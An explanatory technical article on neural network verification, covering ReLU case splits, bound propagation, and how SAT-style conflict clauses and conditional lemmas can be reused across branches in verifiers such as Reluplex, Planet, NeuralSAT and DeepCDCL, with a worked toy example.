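# Reusing lemmas across the branches of a case split in neural network verification

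## Case splits in ReLU verification, and what SAT solvers learn from a failed branch

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which uses mathematics to prove statements about programs. A verifier takes a trained network and a region of possible inputs and determines whether a stated property holds for every input in that region, whereas testing can only check a sample of them. A typical property is that an image classifier gives a photograph the same label when each pixel changes by no more than some small amount.

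Most verifiers for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) pick a neuron that could be either active or inactive, consider each case separately, and keep splitting within each case until every case is resolved. The basic search discards what it derived in one case before moving to the next. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers also search by cases, but they have kept and reused such findings since the 1990s. Over the past decade, several groups have tried to do the same in neural network verification.

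### The query

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and the negation of the desired property. The verifier determines whether the region contains a counterexample, which is an input that makes the negated property true. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, write this as whether there is an x in X for which φ(f(x)) holds, where f is the network, X the region and φ the negated property. If a counterexample exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT). If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the desired property holds throughout the region. A verifier that proves this has refuted the query.

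A ReLU outputs max(0, v), where v is its pre-activation. It is active when v is positive, passing v on unchanged, and inactive when v is negative, outputting zero. These two phases agree at v = 0, and each is linear. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the network is one affine function, and a single linear program decides the query. But N ReLUs have up to 2^N combinations of phases, so a network with 300 ReLUs, small by current standards, has up to about 2 × 10^90. The verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every query.

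Many of these combinations cannot occur inside the input region, and a verifier can often rule them out using bounds on the pre-activations. A ReLU whose lower bound is above zero is active for every input in the region, and one whose upper bound is zero or less is always inactive. A ReLU with a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound is unstable, and only unstable ReLUs can require a case split.

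Here is a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x and t, each anywhere in [-1, 1], and four ReLUs, which go by the names of their outputs:

- h = ReLU(x), g = ReLU(-x), p = ReLU(t)
- y = 1.2 - h - 0.5g + 0.05p
- z = ReLU(y)

The desired property is that z stays above 0.1, so a counterexample is an input with z at most 0.1. No such input exists, because at most one of h and g can be positive for any given x, and y is smallest, at 0.2, when x = 1 and t is at or below zero.

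### Bound propagation

Interval arithmetic is the way to obtain bounds that takes the least computation. The verifier starts from the input intervals and works forward one layer at a time. It computes the lower bound of a weighted sum using the lower end of each interval with a positive weight and the upper end of each interval with a negative weight, and does the reverse for the upper bound. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of its interval with zero.

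In the example, the pre-activations of h, g and p are x, -x and t, all in [-1, 1], so all three ReLUs are unstable and each output lies in [0, 1]. The lower bound on y is 1.2 - 1 - 0.5 + 0 = -0.3, and the upper bound is 1.2 - 0 - 0 + 0.05 = 1.25. With y in [-0.3, 1.25], z is also unstable and could be zero. The intervals therefore do not exclude a counterexample, so the verifier has to split.

The bound of -0.3 is loose because it is reached only when both h = 1 and g = 1, which would require x to be both 1 and -1. Interval arithmetic tracks a range for each neuron but not the connection between neurons that share an input.

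Linear relaxation keeps part of that connection. DeepPoly and CROWN give each neuron a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, then substitute these backwards until only the inputs remain. An unstable ReLU with pre-activation v in [l, u] lies below the line u(v - l)/(u - l), which joins the two ends of its graph, and above the line αv for any slope α between 0 and 1. DeepPoly and CROWN choose the slope by a fixed rule. A later variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. The optimization can stop at any time, because every α in that range gives a valid bound.

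For the example, the upper lines are h ≤ (x + 1)/2 and g ≤ (1 - x)/2, and the lower line for p is p ≥ αt. Substituting gives

y ≥ 1.2 - (x + 1)/2 - (1 - x)/4 + 0.05αt = 0.45 - 0.25x + 0.05αt.

The worst input is x = 1, t = -1, where the right-hand side is 0.2 - 0.05α. With α = 0 the relaxation proves y ≥ 0.2, which is the exact minimum, and with α = 1 it proves only y ≥ 0.15. Either bound refutes the query without splitting. Propagating intervals backwards from z ≤ 0.1 would also refute it, because h then requires x ≥ 0.6 and g requires x ≤ -0.2. The example can therefore illustrate the rules of reuse but not the gains. From here on, all its bounds come from forward interval arithmetic alone.

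Linear relaxation is also loose on networks of realistic size, because every unstable ReLU adds slack that carries into later layers. A verifier could get tighter bounds by solving a full linear program for each one, but *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes this as requiring too much computation to scale. Most verifiers therefore use weaker bounds that are faster to compute, and compensate by splitting.

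### Branch-and-bound

The standard search, branch-and-bound, keeps a list of open subproblems. At the start the list holds one entry, the whole query. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem off the list and compute bounds for it.
2. If the bounds exclude a counterexample, the subproblem is closed: the verifier has refuted it.
3. If they do not, look for an actual counterexample, for instance by running the network on promising inputs. If one turns up, stop with the answer SAT.
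4. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU and put two new subproblems on the list, one in which that ReLU is active and one in which it is inactive.

If the list becomes empty, the query is UNSAT. The search must end because there are finitely many ReLUs to split. Interval bounds may still be inconclusive once every phase is fixed, so a complete verifier then needs an exact method such as linear programming.

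A phase fix is the assumption that one ReLU is active, or that it is inactive. A subproblem's decision trail consists of the phase fixes assumed on the path to it from the root of the search tree. Sibling branches are the two subproblems created by the same split.

Suppose the verifier splits on h first. In the active branch, x lies in [0, 1], so -x is never positive and g is zero. Then y lies in [1.2 - 1, 1.25] = [0.2, 1.25], so z is above 0.1 and the branch closes. In the inactive branch, x lies in [-1, 0], h is zero and y is at least 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7, so this branch closes too. The tree has three nodes, two of them leaves.

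Now suppose the verifier splits on p first. With p active, y still lies in [-0.3, 1.25]; with p inactive, it lies in [-0.3, 1.2]. Neither branch closes, so the verifier has to split on h in both. Under each phase of p, it finds the same two refutations it would have found by splitting on h at the root, and the tree has seven nodes. If the last layer had k neurons like p, each adding a small positive amount to y, and the verifier split on all of them first, it would repeat the argument about h in each of the 2^k resulting branches.

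Much research goes into choosing splits well, and a perfect choice would avoid the wasted work in this example. No heuristic chooses perfectly, and in a large network a neuron that is irrelevant to one refutation may be essential to another. The alternative is to accept some poor splits and limit the wasted work by keeping useful facts derived during the search. These facts, called lemmas, can be tighter bounds, phase fixes or prohibited combinations of phase fixes. Plain branch-and-bound keeps no lemmas and, as Zhou and colleagues point out, passes nothing from a verified branch to the ones still open. Not every fact can be copied across, since one derived in one branch may be false in its sibling. In the example, however, the refutation of "h active" never used p, so it also holds in the sibling branch.

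### Learning from a conflict in SAT

The Boolean satisfiability problem, confusingly also called SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a formula true. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins literals by "or" (written ∨), and a literal is a variable or its negation (written ¬). Three variables and four clauses are enough to see the techniques that matter here:

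1. ¬b ∨ c
2. ¬b ∨ ¬c
3. ¬a ∨ b ∨ c
4. ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c

The older search procedure is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses the value of a variable and then applies unit propagation, which makes the remaining literal in a clause true whenever all the others are false. If every literal in a clause is false, this is a conflict, and DPLL goes back to the last guess and tries the other value.

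The variable a plays the same role here as the neuron p. Suppose DPLL first tries setting a to true, which doesn't force the value of any other variable. It then tries setting b to true, but clause 1 forces c to be true, which violates clause 2. It tries setting b to false, but clause 3 forces c to be true, which violates clause 4. Both values of b have failed, so a must be false. DPLL then tries setting b to true again and runs into the same conflict between clauses 1 and 2 before it sets b to false, which satisfies all four clauses.

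Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) avoids that repetition. At the first conflict, the solver traces which assignments caused it. Clause 2 failed because b and c were both true, and clause 1 had forced c to be true once b was. The value of a played no part. Combining clauses 1 and 2 to eliminate c gives the new clause ¬b. The solver adds this clause to the formula, jumps back past the guess about a, and fixes b to false for the rest of the search. If it then guesses a true again, clauses 3 and 4 conflict, and the same analysis yields ¬a.

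A conflict clause records that certain literals cannot all be true together. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes each conflict clause as the negation of a partial assignment that led to unsatisfiability, and notes that the original formula implies it. That implication makes the clause safe to reuse. The solver found ¬b while assuming a, but it derived ¬b only from clauses 1 and 2, which hold whatever the value of a. Shorter clauses exclude more of the search space. A clause with three literals rules out one combination of three values, while a clause with a single literal, called a unit lemma, halves the space.

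### Probing and the dilemma rule

CDCL learns from conflicts that arise during search, but a solver can also look for conflicts deliberately by probing. It sets a literal tentatively, runs unit propagation, records what follows, and undoes the assignment. If propagation ends in a conflict, the literal has failed and its negation is a new fact; this is failed-literal probing. In the formula above, probing b fails through clauses 1 and 2, so the solver has ¬b before it makes any decision. Probing a before ¬b is known shows nothing, because clauses 3 and 4 each still have two open literals. Once ¬b is in place, probing a fails too, so it can be useful to repeat a probe after the solver has learned other facts.

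A probe that does not fail still provides information. Setting c to true forces b to be false by clause 2, and the solver may record the implication from c to ¬b for later use. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, point out that modern SAT solvers periodically pause their search to do this kind of exploration, called inprocessing, and that network verifiers had no counterpart.

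The dilemma rule comes from a proof procedure that the logician Gunnar Stålmarck devised around 1990. The solver tries both values of a variable, propagates in each case, and keeps every conclusion that the two cases share. For example, suppose the solver splits on c. If c is true, clause 2 forces b to be false, and then clause 4 forces a to be false. If c is false, clause 1 forces b to be false, and clause 3 forces a to be false. Neither case contains a conflict, so failed-literal probing on c would have found nothing. But a and b are false in both cases, so ¬a and ¬b hold whatever the value of c. When one case ends in a conflict, the solver keeps everything from the other, so failed-literal probing is a special case of the dilemma rule.

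The rule applies to numbers as well as truth values. An interval that contains a neuron's bounds in both cases, called the hull bound, holds without either assumption.

### From SAT to SMT

A phase fix resembles a literal, so a SAT solver can choose ReLU phases, but it cannot handle weights and inequalities. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) therefore pairs the SAT solver with a theory solver, a second program that reasons about arithmetic. This combination is called DPLL(T), or CDCL(T) when the Boolean part learns clauses, where T stands for the theory.

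The SAT solver has one Boolean variable for each phase decision, and it proposes a partial assignment. The theory solver translates the assignment into inequalities and checks them against its constraints on the network and the property. It may report that the assignment forces another phase, as "h active" forces "g inactive" in the example. If it finds a contradiction, it must return a conflict clause that identifies the phase fixes responsible. The SAT solver adds the clause, backtracks and tries another assignment, until either an assignment passes every check or the clauses alone become contradictory.

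How much work this saves depends almost entirely on the clause the theory solver returns. In the unlucky order, with p before h, the SAT solver assumes p active, then h active, and the theory solver finds a contradiction. If it builds the clause from the whole trail, the clause rules out only the case where p and h are both active, which has just been refuted. The solver must still refute h inactive under p active, and both phases of h under p inactive. That makes four refutations, as many as plain branch-and-bound needed. If the theory solver instead detects that p was irrelevant to the contradiction, it returns the clause "h is not active". The SAT solver then fixes h to inactive at the root, and one more check refutes that case, for a total of two refutations.

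A SAT solver can produce these explanations with almost no extra work, because it records a clause as the reason for every literal it propagates. A bound computation in a network combines the phase fixes and the weights into a number, and by default it keeps no record of which phase fixes that number depended on. Theory checks also take much more computation than unit propagation, which follows a few pointers through a list of clauses. A theory check may require a pass through every layer or a run of a linear programming solver. Each check that a good clause avoids therefore saves more work than in SAT, but each probe also takes more work.

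Perhaps for that reason, network verifiers have been slow to adopt the full SMT design. Isac and colleagues write that most of them either merge Boolean and arithmetic reasoning completely or separate them so much that little information passes between them.

### Verifiers and benchmarks

Most recent experiments on reuse use one of two verifiers. One is Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and is built around a linear programming engine based on the simplex method. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its search as a form of DPLL(T) and lists clause learning as work in progress. By default, Marabou computes DeepPoly/CROWN bounds at each new search state. It fixes a ReLU's phase by changing a variable's bounds instead of adding equations to the linear program, which Wu and colleagues found cut the simplex engine's running time by over 50%.

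The other verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and relies on linear bound propagation, which lets it process many subproblems in parallel. It can process far more subproblems than Marabou but gets less information from each, so a technique that helps one verifier may not help the other.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has been held yearly since 2020. It runs each tool on machines of equal cost, awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives no bonus for speed within the time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN came first in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Marabou did not take part that year; in 2023 it finished second overall and first among the CPU tools.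 The ranking compares whole programs, and the winning version of α,β-CROWN combines conflict clauses in the form of linear inequalities with optimised bounds, integer programming for small networks and much else. Measuring what the clauses contributed would require comparing the same verifier with and without them.

Seven families of benchmarks recur in such comparisons. The descriptions of MNIST and NAP follow *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and the rest follow Ladner and colleagues.

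- ACAS Xu: 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. The queries test ten safety properties.
- MNIST: fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits. Davis and colleagues use one network with 20 layers of 20 neurons and three with two, four and six layers of 256.
- SafeNLP: sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. A query asks whether any point in a box around the rewordings of a sentence gets the wrong class.
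- NAP: queries whose input region is a neural activation pattern, which tends to make the region broad and numerically awkward.
- NN4Sys: networks that take over tasks in computer systems, such as looking up database entries or setting the bitrate of a video. The queries concern prediction error and monotonicity.
- CIFAR: convolutional classifiers of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels. The competition's version uses two deep residual networks with 100 classes.
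- TinyImageNet: a residual network that sorts slightly larger photographs into 200 classes.

For the competition's CIFAR and TinyImageNet sets, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. Nearly all the remaining UNSAT queries therefore need tighter bounds or a search, and are harder than a random sample would be. About 18% of the CIFAR instances have known counterexamples. Reuse helps little on those instances if the verifier starts with an attack (a fast search for a violating input), because a successful attack ends the run before the first split.

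## When a fact found in one branch holds in the other

Suppose the verifier splits the example on h and starts with the inactive branch, where y is at least 0.7. That bound is false in the active branch, where y is 0.2 at x = 1 and t = -1.

Copying the bound into the active branch doesn't change the answer to this query, which is UNSAT either way. But suppose a counterexample is any input with z at most 0.3, instead of 0.1. Then x = 1, t = -1 is a counterexample in the active branch. The inactive branch still closes, since 0.7 is above 0.3. With the copied bound, the active branch closes too, and the verifier wrongly reports that the property holds.

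The statement "if h is inactive, then y is at least 0.7" is safe to copy to the other branch because it is true for every input in the region, including x = 1, where h is active. The verifier can keep the statement for the whole search and apply the bound whenever it again assumes that h is inactive.

### The conditions attached to a fact

Suppose the verifier derives a fact F from the query Q and the decision trail D of a subproblem. This shows only that F holds for every counterexample that satisfies D. Most derivations need only some of the phase fixes in D. If U is the set of phase fixes that this derivation needed, then "if U, then F" follows from Q alone and holds in every branch. When U is empty, F itself follows from Q and is a global fact. Otherwise F is a local fact, and the verifier may use it only in subproblems where every phase fix in U holds.

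A fact found in one branch can be used outside it if the fact follows from the query alone, or if the decisions used to derive it are stated as conditions. In the second case, the fact is a conditional lemma.

The set U must include decisions that the derivation used indirectly. For example, refuting "h active" relies on g = 0. Here, g = 0 follows from h being active, so it adds no condition. If g = 0 had instead come from an earlier decision to make g inactive, that decision would belong in U.

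A conflict clause is a conditional lemma "if U, then F" in which F is a contradiction, so the phase fixes in U cannot all hold.

The verifier can also remove a phase fix in U from the lemma's conditions later, if it shows that the fix follows from the query. Davis and Wu rely on this when they repeat their probes during the search. They probe again only when no branching decision is in force, so every remaining phase fix follows from the query, and anything the new probes find holds in every branch.

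### Bounds that stay in their subtree

Each child subproblem in the search tree has all its parent's constraints plus one more, so any fact that holds in a subproblem also holds in all its descendants.

A Marabou proof of UNSAT is a tree of case splits, with a list of derived bounds at each node. Isac and colleagues explain that a derived bound applies only in the subtree below the node where it was derived. In their worked example, one ReLU has the pre-activation 2a + b, where a and b are inputs between 0 and 1. This sum is never negative, so the verifier can mark the ReLU as active at the root, and both leaves inherit the fact. Neither leaf needs it for its refutation, so a fact that holds in every branch is not necessarily useful.

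The subtree rule treats every bound as if it depended on all the decisions above it, which is safe but misses some reuse. Suppose the verifier splits on p and then on h, and derives that y is at least 0.7 where both are inactive. The bound also holds where p is active and h is inactive. But the only subtree that contains both nodes is the whole tree, which includes nodes where h is active and the bound is false. A conditional lemma isn't tied to a subtree, so the verifier can use it at both nodes.

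A SAT solver cannot store a numerical bound, but it can store what the bound implies about the phases. If y is at least 0.7, then z is active, so the lemma gives the clause "h is active or z is active". This clause is valid in every branch, though it no longer contains the bound of 0.7. Another option is to keep the weaker of the two siblings' bounds, which needs no condition. A later section covers that rule.

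### Sound clauses that save no work

A clause can be valid everywhere and still be useless. When the verifier splits on p before h, clauses that cover the full decision trail save none of the four refutations, while clauses that leave out p save two. To see why, suppose the verifier begins with p inactive and refutes both phases of h. The full-trail clauses are:

- p is active or h is inactive
- p is active or h is active

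Both clauses are sound. Together they imply that p is active, which means only that the branch just searched contains no counterexample. In the sibling branch, p is active, so both clauses are true whatever the phase of h. They rule out nothing there, and the verifier has to refute both phases of h again.

Without p, the clauses "h is inactive" and "h is active" contradict each other, so the verifier never opens the sibling branch. Leaving out p is justified because its phase made no difference to either refutation. The output of p is never negative and has a positive weight in y, so the lower bound on y uses p = 0 whether or not the verifier has fixed p. That bound is 0.2 with h active and 0.7 with h inactive.

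The same thing happens in any search tree. The paths from the root to a refuted subproblem and to any subproblem in a different branch run together up to some split, where they take opposite phases of one ReLU. The full-trail clause from the refuted subproblem includes the opposite of the phase its own path assumed at that split, which is the phase the other path assumed. The clause is therefore already true in the other subproblem, no matter which ReLUs the verifier splits on afterwards, so it can never prune another branch of the tree that produced it.

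Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a refuted subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. The resulting constraint requires at least one of them to be active. In the other branch of the split on neuron 1, that neuron is active, so the constraint already holds. They conclude that such constraints are often unhelpful unless the verifier shortens them or uses them in a different search tree.

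A different tree may make the splits in another order. If the search restarted and assumed h active first, the clause "p is active or h is inactive" would fix p as active without a split. So full-trail clauses can still be worth keeping for a restart or a later query.

Within one tree, even partly shortening the clauses helps, because each irrelevant neuron left in them doubles the number of refutations. If the verifier splits on two irrelevant neurons like p before h, dropping one of them from the clauses reduces the refutations from eight to four.

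Shorter clauses are also stronger as linear inequalities. Let the indicator a_h be 1 when h is active and 0 when it is inactive, and define a_p likewise. The clause "p is active or h is inactive" becomes the inequality, or cut, a_h ≤ a_p, and "h is inactive" becomes a_h ≤ 0. A linear relaxation allows fractional indicators, so a_h = a_p = 0.5 satisfies the first cut but violates the second. Zhou and colleagues prove in general that a cut built from only some of the phase fixes is strictly stronger than one built from all of them. For the same reason, the program in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) discards a new conflict if it already holds one that uses a subset of the same phase fixes.

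Shortening a clause is sound only if the remaining decisions are still enough to refute the subproblem. In the version of the query with the threshold at 0.3, the verifier can refute the case where p and h are both inactive, which gives the clause "p is active or h is active". This can be shortened to "h is active", but not to "p is active", because the counterexample x = 1, t = -1 has p inactive. The verifier therefore has to identify which decisions the refutation depends on. Isac and colleagues get this from the proof of the refutation, while Zhou and colleagues remove some decisions and recompute the bounds.

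### True of the network, or only of counterexamples

With the threshold at 0.3, the verifier refutes the inactive branch of h and derives "h is active". This is true of every counterexample, because z can be at most 0.3 only when x is at least 0.9. It is false for the network in general, since h is inactive at x = -0.5.

With the original threshold of 0.1 there are no counterexamples, so any statement is trivially true of all of them, including both "h is active" and "h is inactive". The verifier can therefore soundly learn two clauses that contradict each other, and the contradiction proves the query UNSAT.

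Whether a fact is about the network or only about counterexamples depends on whether its derivation uses the property. "If h is inactive, then y is at least 0.7" follows from the weights and the input region alone. Concluding that h is active also requires the property, because a y of at least 0.7 rules out a counterexample only if the threshold is below 0.7. Some conflict clauses don't need the property either. For example, h and g cannot both be active, because x cannot be both positive and negative.

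Any bound computed using a property-dependent clause also depends on the property. For example, once the verifier has learned "h is inactive" for the original query, it can propagate bounds from the root and find that y is at least 0.7. The network alone can violate this bound (it gives y = 0.2 at x = 1), even though the bound looks like an ordinary one.

When the verifier moves on to another property of the same network over the same input region, facts about the network remain true. A clause that depends on the old property is safe to reuse if every counterexample to the new query is also a counterexample to the old one. Elsaleh and colleagues call the new query a refinement of the old one when both use the same network and the new input region and set of forbidden outputs lie within the old ones. They prove that every conflict clause from a query remains valid for any refinement of it.

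The verifier can keep its clauses when the threshold is lowered from 0.1 to 0.05, because this is a refinement. If the threshold is instead raised to 0.3, which is not a refinement, keeping the clause "h is inactive" would remove every counterexample. The remaining branch has y at least 0.7, so the verifier would close it and wrongly return UNSAT.

The other clause, "h is active", would still hold after the change, as it would for any threshold below 0.7, but the clause doesn't include that number. A verifier that had stored the conditional bound could compare 0.7 with the new threshold and derive the clause again. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid the issue in their experiments, where the forbidden outputs stay the same and only the input region changes.

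Davis and Wu seem to claim too much when they describe their lemmas as facts about a network under an input domain rather than about the query that produced them. Their soundness proof covers only points that satisfy the query. Their solver also adds shortened conflict clauses from refuted subproblems to the same store, and those refutations can depend on the property. To reuse the store for an unrelated property, a verifier would have to record which lemmas it derived without using the original property and discard the rest.

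### Deciding a query and finding a minimum

Zhou and colleagues write verification as a minimisation problem. A function f measures the margin by which an input satisfies the property, and the property holds if the minimum of f over the region is at least zero. In the example with the original threshold, f can be y - 0.1. Its minimum is 0.1, reached at x = 1 with t at or below zero.

Their verifier closes a subproblem as soon as the lower bound on f reaches zero, without needing to find that minimum. It therefore closes the active branch of h, where f is at least 0.1, and learns "h is inactive". This is sound for deciding the query because the branch contains no counterexample.

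A program that computes the exact minimum cannot use the clause, because the minimum lies in the branch that the clause removes. With the clause, the program would return 0.6, the smallest value with h inactive. It may discard a branch only when the lower bound on f there is no smaller than the best value found so far. For example, if it has already evaluated x = 1, t = -1 and found f = 0.1, it can discard the inactive branch, where f is at least 0.6.

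Zhou and colleagues call their cuts "globally valid" and define a cut as an inequality that removes no feasible integer solution. In the minimisation problem, however, x = 1 with h active is a feasible solution, and the cut for "h is inactive" removes it. The cut meets the definition only if the problem also requires f to be negative, so that its only feasible solutions are counterexamples.

A bound computed with these cuts can therefore determine whether a counterexample exists, but it is not a reliable estimate of the margin. With "h is inactive" imposed, the lower bound on f at the root is 0.6, which is six times the network's actual safety margin.

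### The bounds have to be sound

All of this assumes that the bounding procedure is sound, meaning that the interval it computes for a neuron contains every value the neuron can take under the current assumptions. Davis and Wu state this as a premise of their theorem that the lemmas they learn by probing are valid. The bounds don't have to be tight. If an interval is too wide, the verifier may miss a refutation or a lemma and search for longer, but it won't learn a false lemma.

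An interval that is too narrow can produce a false lemma, and reuse then carries the error into other branches. Suppose the threshold in the query is 0.3 and the verifier splits on p, starting with p active. With h also active, the correct lower bound on y is 0.2, but a bug makes the verifier compute 0.31 and close the subproblem. Plain branch-and-bound would still search the branch with p inactive and could find the counterexample x = 1, t = -1 there, and a full-trail clause would also leave that branch open. Shortening the clause to "h is inactive" would make it more useful if the refutation were correct, but here the shorter clause excludes the counterexample in both branches, and the verifier returns UNSAT.

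Rounding errors can have the same effect as a bug. Isac and colleagues report that their verifier, PICID, wrongly returned UNSAT on one query for which Marabou had returned SAT, and they name numerical instability as a possible cause.

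## Reluplex, Planet, NeuralSAT and DeepCDCL: the first verifiers to learn from conflicts

To shorten a clause safely, a verifier must identify which of its decisions the refutation needed. Work on this problem began in 2017 with Reluplex and Planet, which borrowed from SMT solvers. In 2023 and 2024, NeuralSAT and DeepCDCL came closer to the full clause-learning loop of a SAT solver.

### Reluplex: undoing several splits at once

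Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method to ReLUs and is the predecessor of Marabou. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable and tightens them as it searches. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, no value is left for that variable, so the subproblem contains no counterexample.

The crossed bounds may come from a split made before the most recent one. Suppose that in the example query the verifier assumes h active, then p active, and only then finds a contradiction in y. The property requires y to be at most 0.1, while h active makes y at least 0.2, and neither bound depends on p. Undoing only the split on p and trying p inactive would therefore lead to the same contradiction. Reluplex can instead trace the crossed bounds back to the split on h, undo both splits and continue with h inactive, which is called a backjump in SAT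 solving.

A backjump saves work only on splits made after the one that caused the conflict. A verifier that backjumps but stores no clauses still has to refute "h active" under each phase of p if it splits on p before h.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the missing clauses to Reluplex's design, which handles the two phases of a ReLU inside the arithmetic solver and splits only on demand. This avoids making a SAT solver search an enormous number of phase combinations, but in their view it also loses most of the benefit of clause learning and restarts.

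### Planet: finding the responsible phases by linear programming

They say the same of Planet, Ehlers's 2017 verifier, but here they seem to be wrong. Planet uses a SAT solver to assign phases to ReLUs and a linear program to check each partial assignment against a relaxation of the network. When the linear program is infeasible, Planet looks for a small set of the assigned phases that explains the infeasibility and gives the SAT solver a clause that rules out that set. Isac and colleagues accordingly list Planet among the earlier attempts to find non-trivial conflict clauses.

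The method for finding the set is elastic filtering, which comes from work on infeasible linear programs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCDCL*, adopted it from Planet and describe the steps:

1. Give each phase fix on the trail a slack variable, which measures by how much the solution may violate that phase fix.
2. Minimise the sum of the slacks.
3. Take the phase fix with the largest violation and set its slack to zero, so that it must hold exactly.
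4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program is infeasible. The phase fixes with zero slack are the conflict.

The example query with the threshold at 0.3 shows how this removes an irrelevant decision. Suppose the trail is "p active, h inactive". The linear program contains the input ranges, the linear relaxation of every ReLU as computed at the root, and the requirement that y is at most 0.3. The phase fixes add the constraints t ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, which become t ≥ -s_p and x ≤ s_h when slack variables are added.

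The relaxation gives y ≥ 0.45 - 0.25x, so y can be at most 0.3 only if x is at least 0.6. The optimal solution therefore has s_h = 0.6 and s_p = 0. The filter then sets s_h to zero, which forces x ≤ 0. This makes y at least 0.45, so the program is infeasible. The conflict consists of "h inactive" alone, and the clause is "h is active". The conflict omits the decision about p because the solver never had to violate it.

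This took two linear programs for a clause with one literal. If the filter adds one phase fix per round, a clause with k literals takes k + 1 linear programs, all solved after the verifier has refuted the subproblem. The resulting explanation is always sufficient but may not be the shortest, since later phase fixes can make an earlier one unnecessary.

The verifier in the example had to compute the relaxation at the root. If it had done so with p already active, the numbers in the linear program could depend on p even after the filter dropped p from the conflict, and the clause could be false. However, root relaxations are looser. Liu and colleagues criticise Planet for making too little use of how a split affects the bounds of other neurons, and for leaving the choice of splits to a SAT solver that has no information about the network. Isac and colleagues object to the repeated calls to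 the linear programming solver.

### One loop of NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT replaced most of the linear programming with fast bound propagation. It gives every ReLU a Boolean variable that is true when the ReLU is active. The initial clauses only require each ReLU to be either active or inactive, which is true of any network, so Boolean propagation can't deduce anything until the first conflict. NeuralSAT runs two attacks before the search begins.

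The loop then goes as follows.

1. *Decision.* For each undecided ReLU, a heuristic estimates how much a split would tighten the bounds on the output. NeuralSAT picks a promising ReLU and assigns it a phase at random.
2. *Propagation.* NeuralSAT applies unit propagation to its learned clauses. It records the clause behind each forced phase in an implication graph, whose edges run from the phases that forced an assignment to the phase they forced.
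3. *Theory check.* A linear program tests the phases assigned so far, ignoring the ReLUs that are still undecided. If it is feasible, NeuralSAT tightens the input bounds and computes a linear relaxation of the whole network. Either test can refute the subproblem. If neither does, NeuralSAT fixes every undecided ReLU whose new bounds have only one sign.
4. *Conflict analysis.* After a refutation, NeuralSAT works backwards through the implication graph and combines clauses until it has one that will force a new assignment after backtracking. It stores this clause and returns to the second most recent decision level that the clause mentions.
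5. *Restart.* After 300 subproblems or 50 seconds, NeuralSAT discards all its decisions, keeps the learned clauses and begins again with a different order of splits.

Fixing every ReLU whose phase the bounds determine is a strategy that SMT solvers usually avoid as too slow, but Duong and colleagues measured an average overhead of about 4%. The overhead is low because bounding the output already produces the bounds on hidden neurons.

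### What NeuralSAT's clauses contain

Conflict analysis can produce short clauses when the conflict is among clauses that NeuralSAT already has. In an example from Duong and colleagues, two clauses force incompatible phases at the sixth decision level. Combining the clauses that led to the conflict gives a new clause with only two literals, one from level 3 and one from level 6. The other four decisions did not contribute to the conflict, and the search jumps back to level 3.

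In NeuralSAT, the clauses that enter conflict analysis begin with refutations by the theory check. The published pseudocode for that check returns only "true" or "false", without identifying the phases responsible, and the paper doesn't specify which clause conflict analysis starts from after such a refutation.

In a small worked example, two ReLUs are both active when the check fails. The phase of one implied the phase of the other, so the learned clause includes only the first. This suggests that NeuralSAT starts from everything on the trail and replaces each implied phase with the decisions behind it. If so, no step tests whether the refutation needed all of those decisions. However, one illustration of a search tree contains a clause that omits an earlier decision on its path, with no explanation of how NeuralSAT derived it.

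If the clauses contain every decision on the trail, the loop searches in the same order as plain branch-and-bound. In the original example, the trail "p active, h active" gives the full clause "p is inactive or h is inactive". The second most recent decision level in this clause is p's, so NeuralSAT undoes only h, and the clause then forces h to be inactive. Branch-and-bound would have gone to the same subproblem next. Full-trail clauses help only in a tree with a different order of splits, so on this reading NeuralSAT's clauses from theory checks save work only after a restart.

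Duong and colleagues cite the length of the clauses as evidence of pruning. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause has 16 literals, so it rules out 2^62,448 combinations of phases. But refuting any subproblem 16 splits deep rules out just as many, even if the verifier records no clause. The clauses' length would be evidence of reuse only if they were much shorter than the trails they came from, and the paper doesn't give the trails' lengths.

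### The restart experiment

The main ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes) compares NeuralSAT with and without restarts on 60 UNSAT robustness queries for 42 image classifiers. Duong and colleagues generated the queries to be hard and discarded any that the verifiers α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. With a limit of 1,800 seconds per query, NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. It restarted at most three times on any query.

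This would fit the reading above, in which the clauses become useful once the order of splits changes. But a restart also gives the search another chance to find a good order, which can help after a bad start even if the verifier has learned nothing. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without clauses would bring little, because it amounts to running the program again with another random seed, but they didn't test this. Both versions in the experiment learn clauses, so it is unknown how much the clauses contribute to the gain from restarts.

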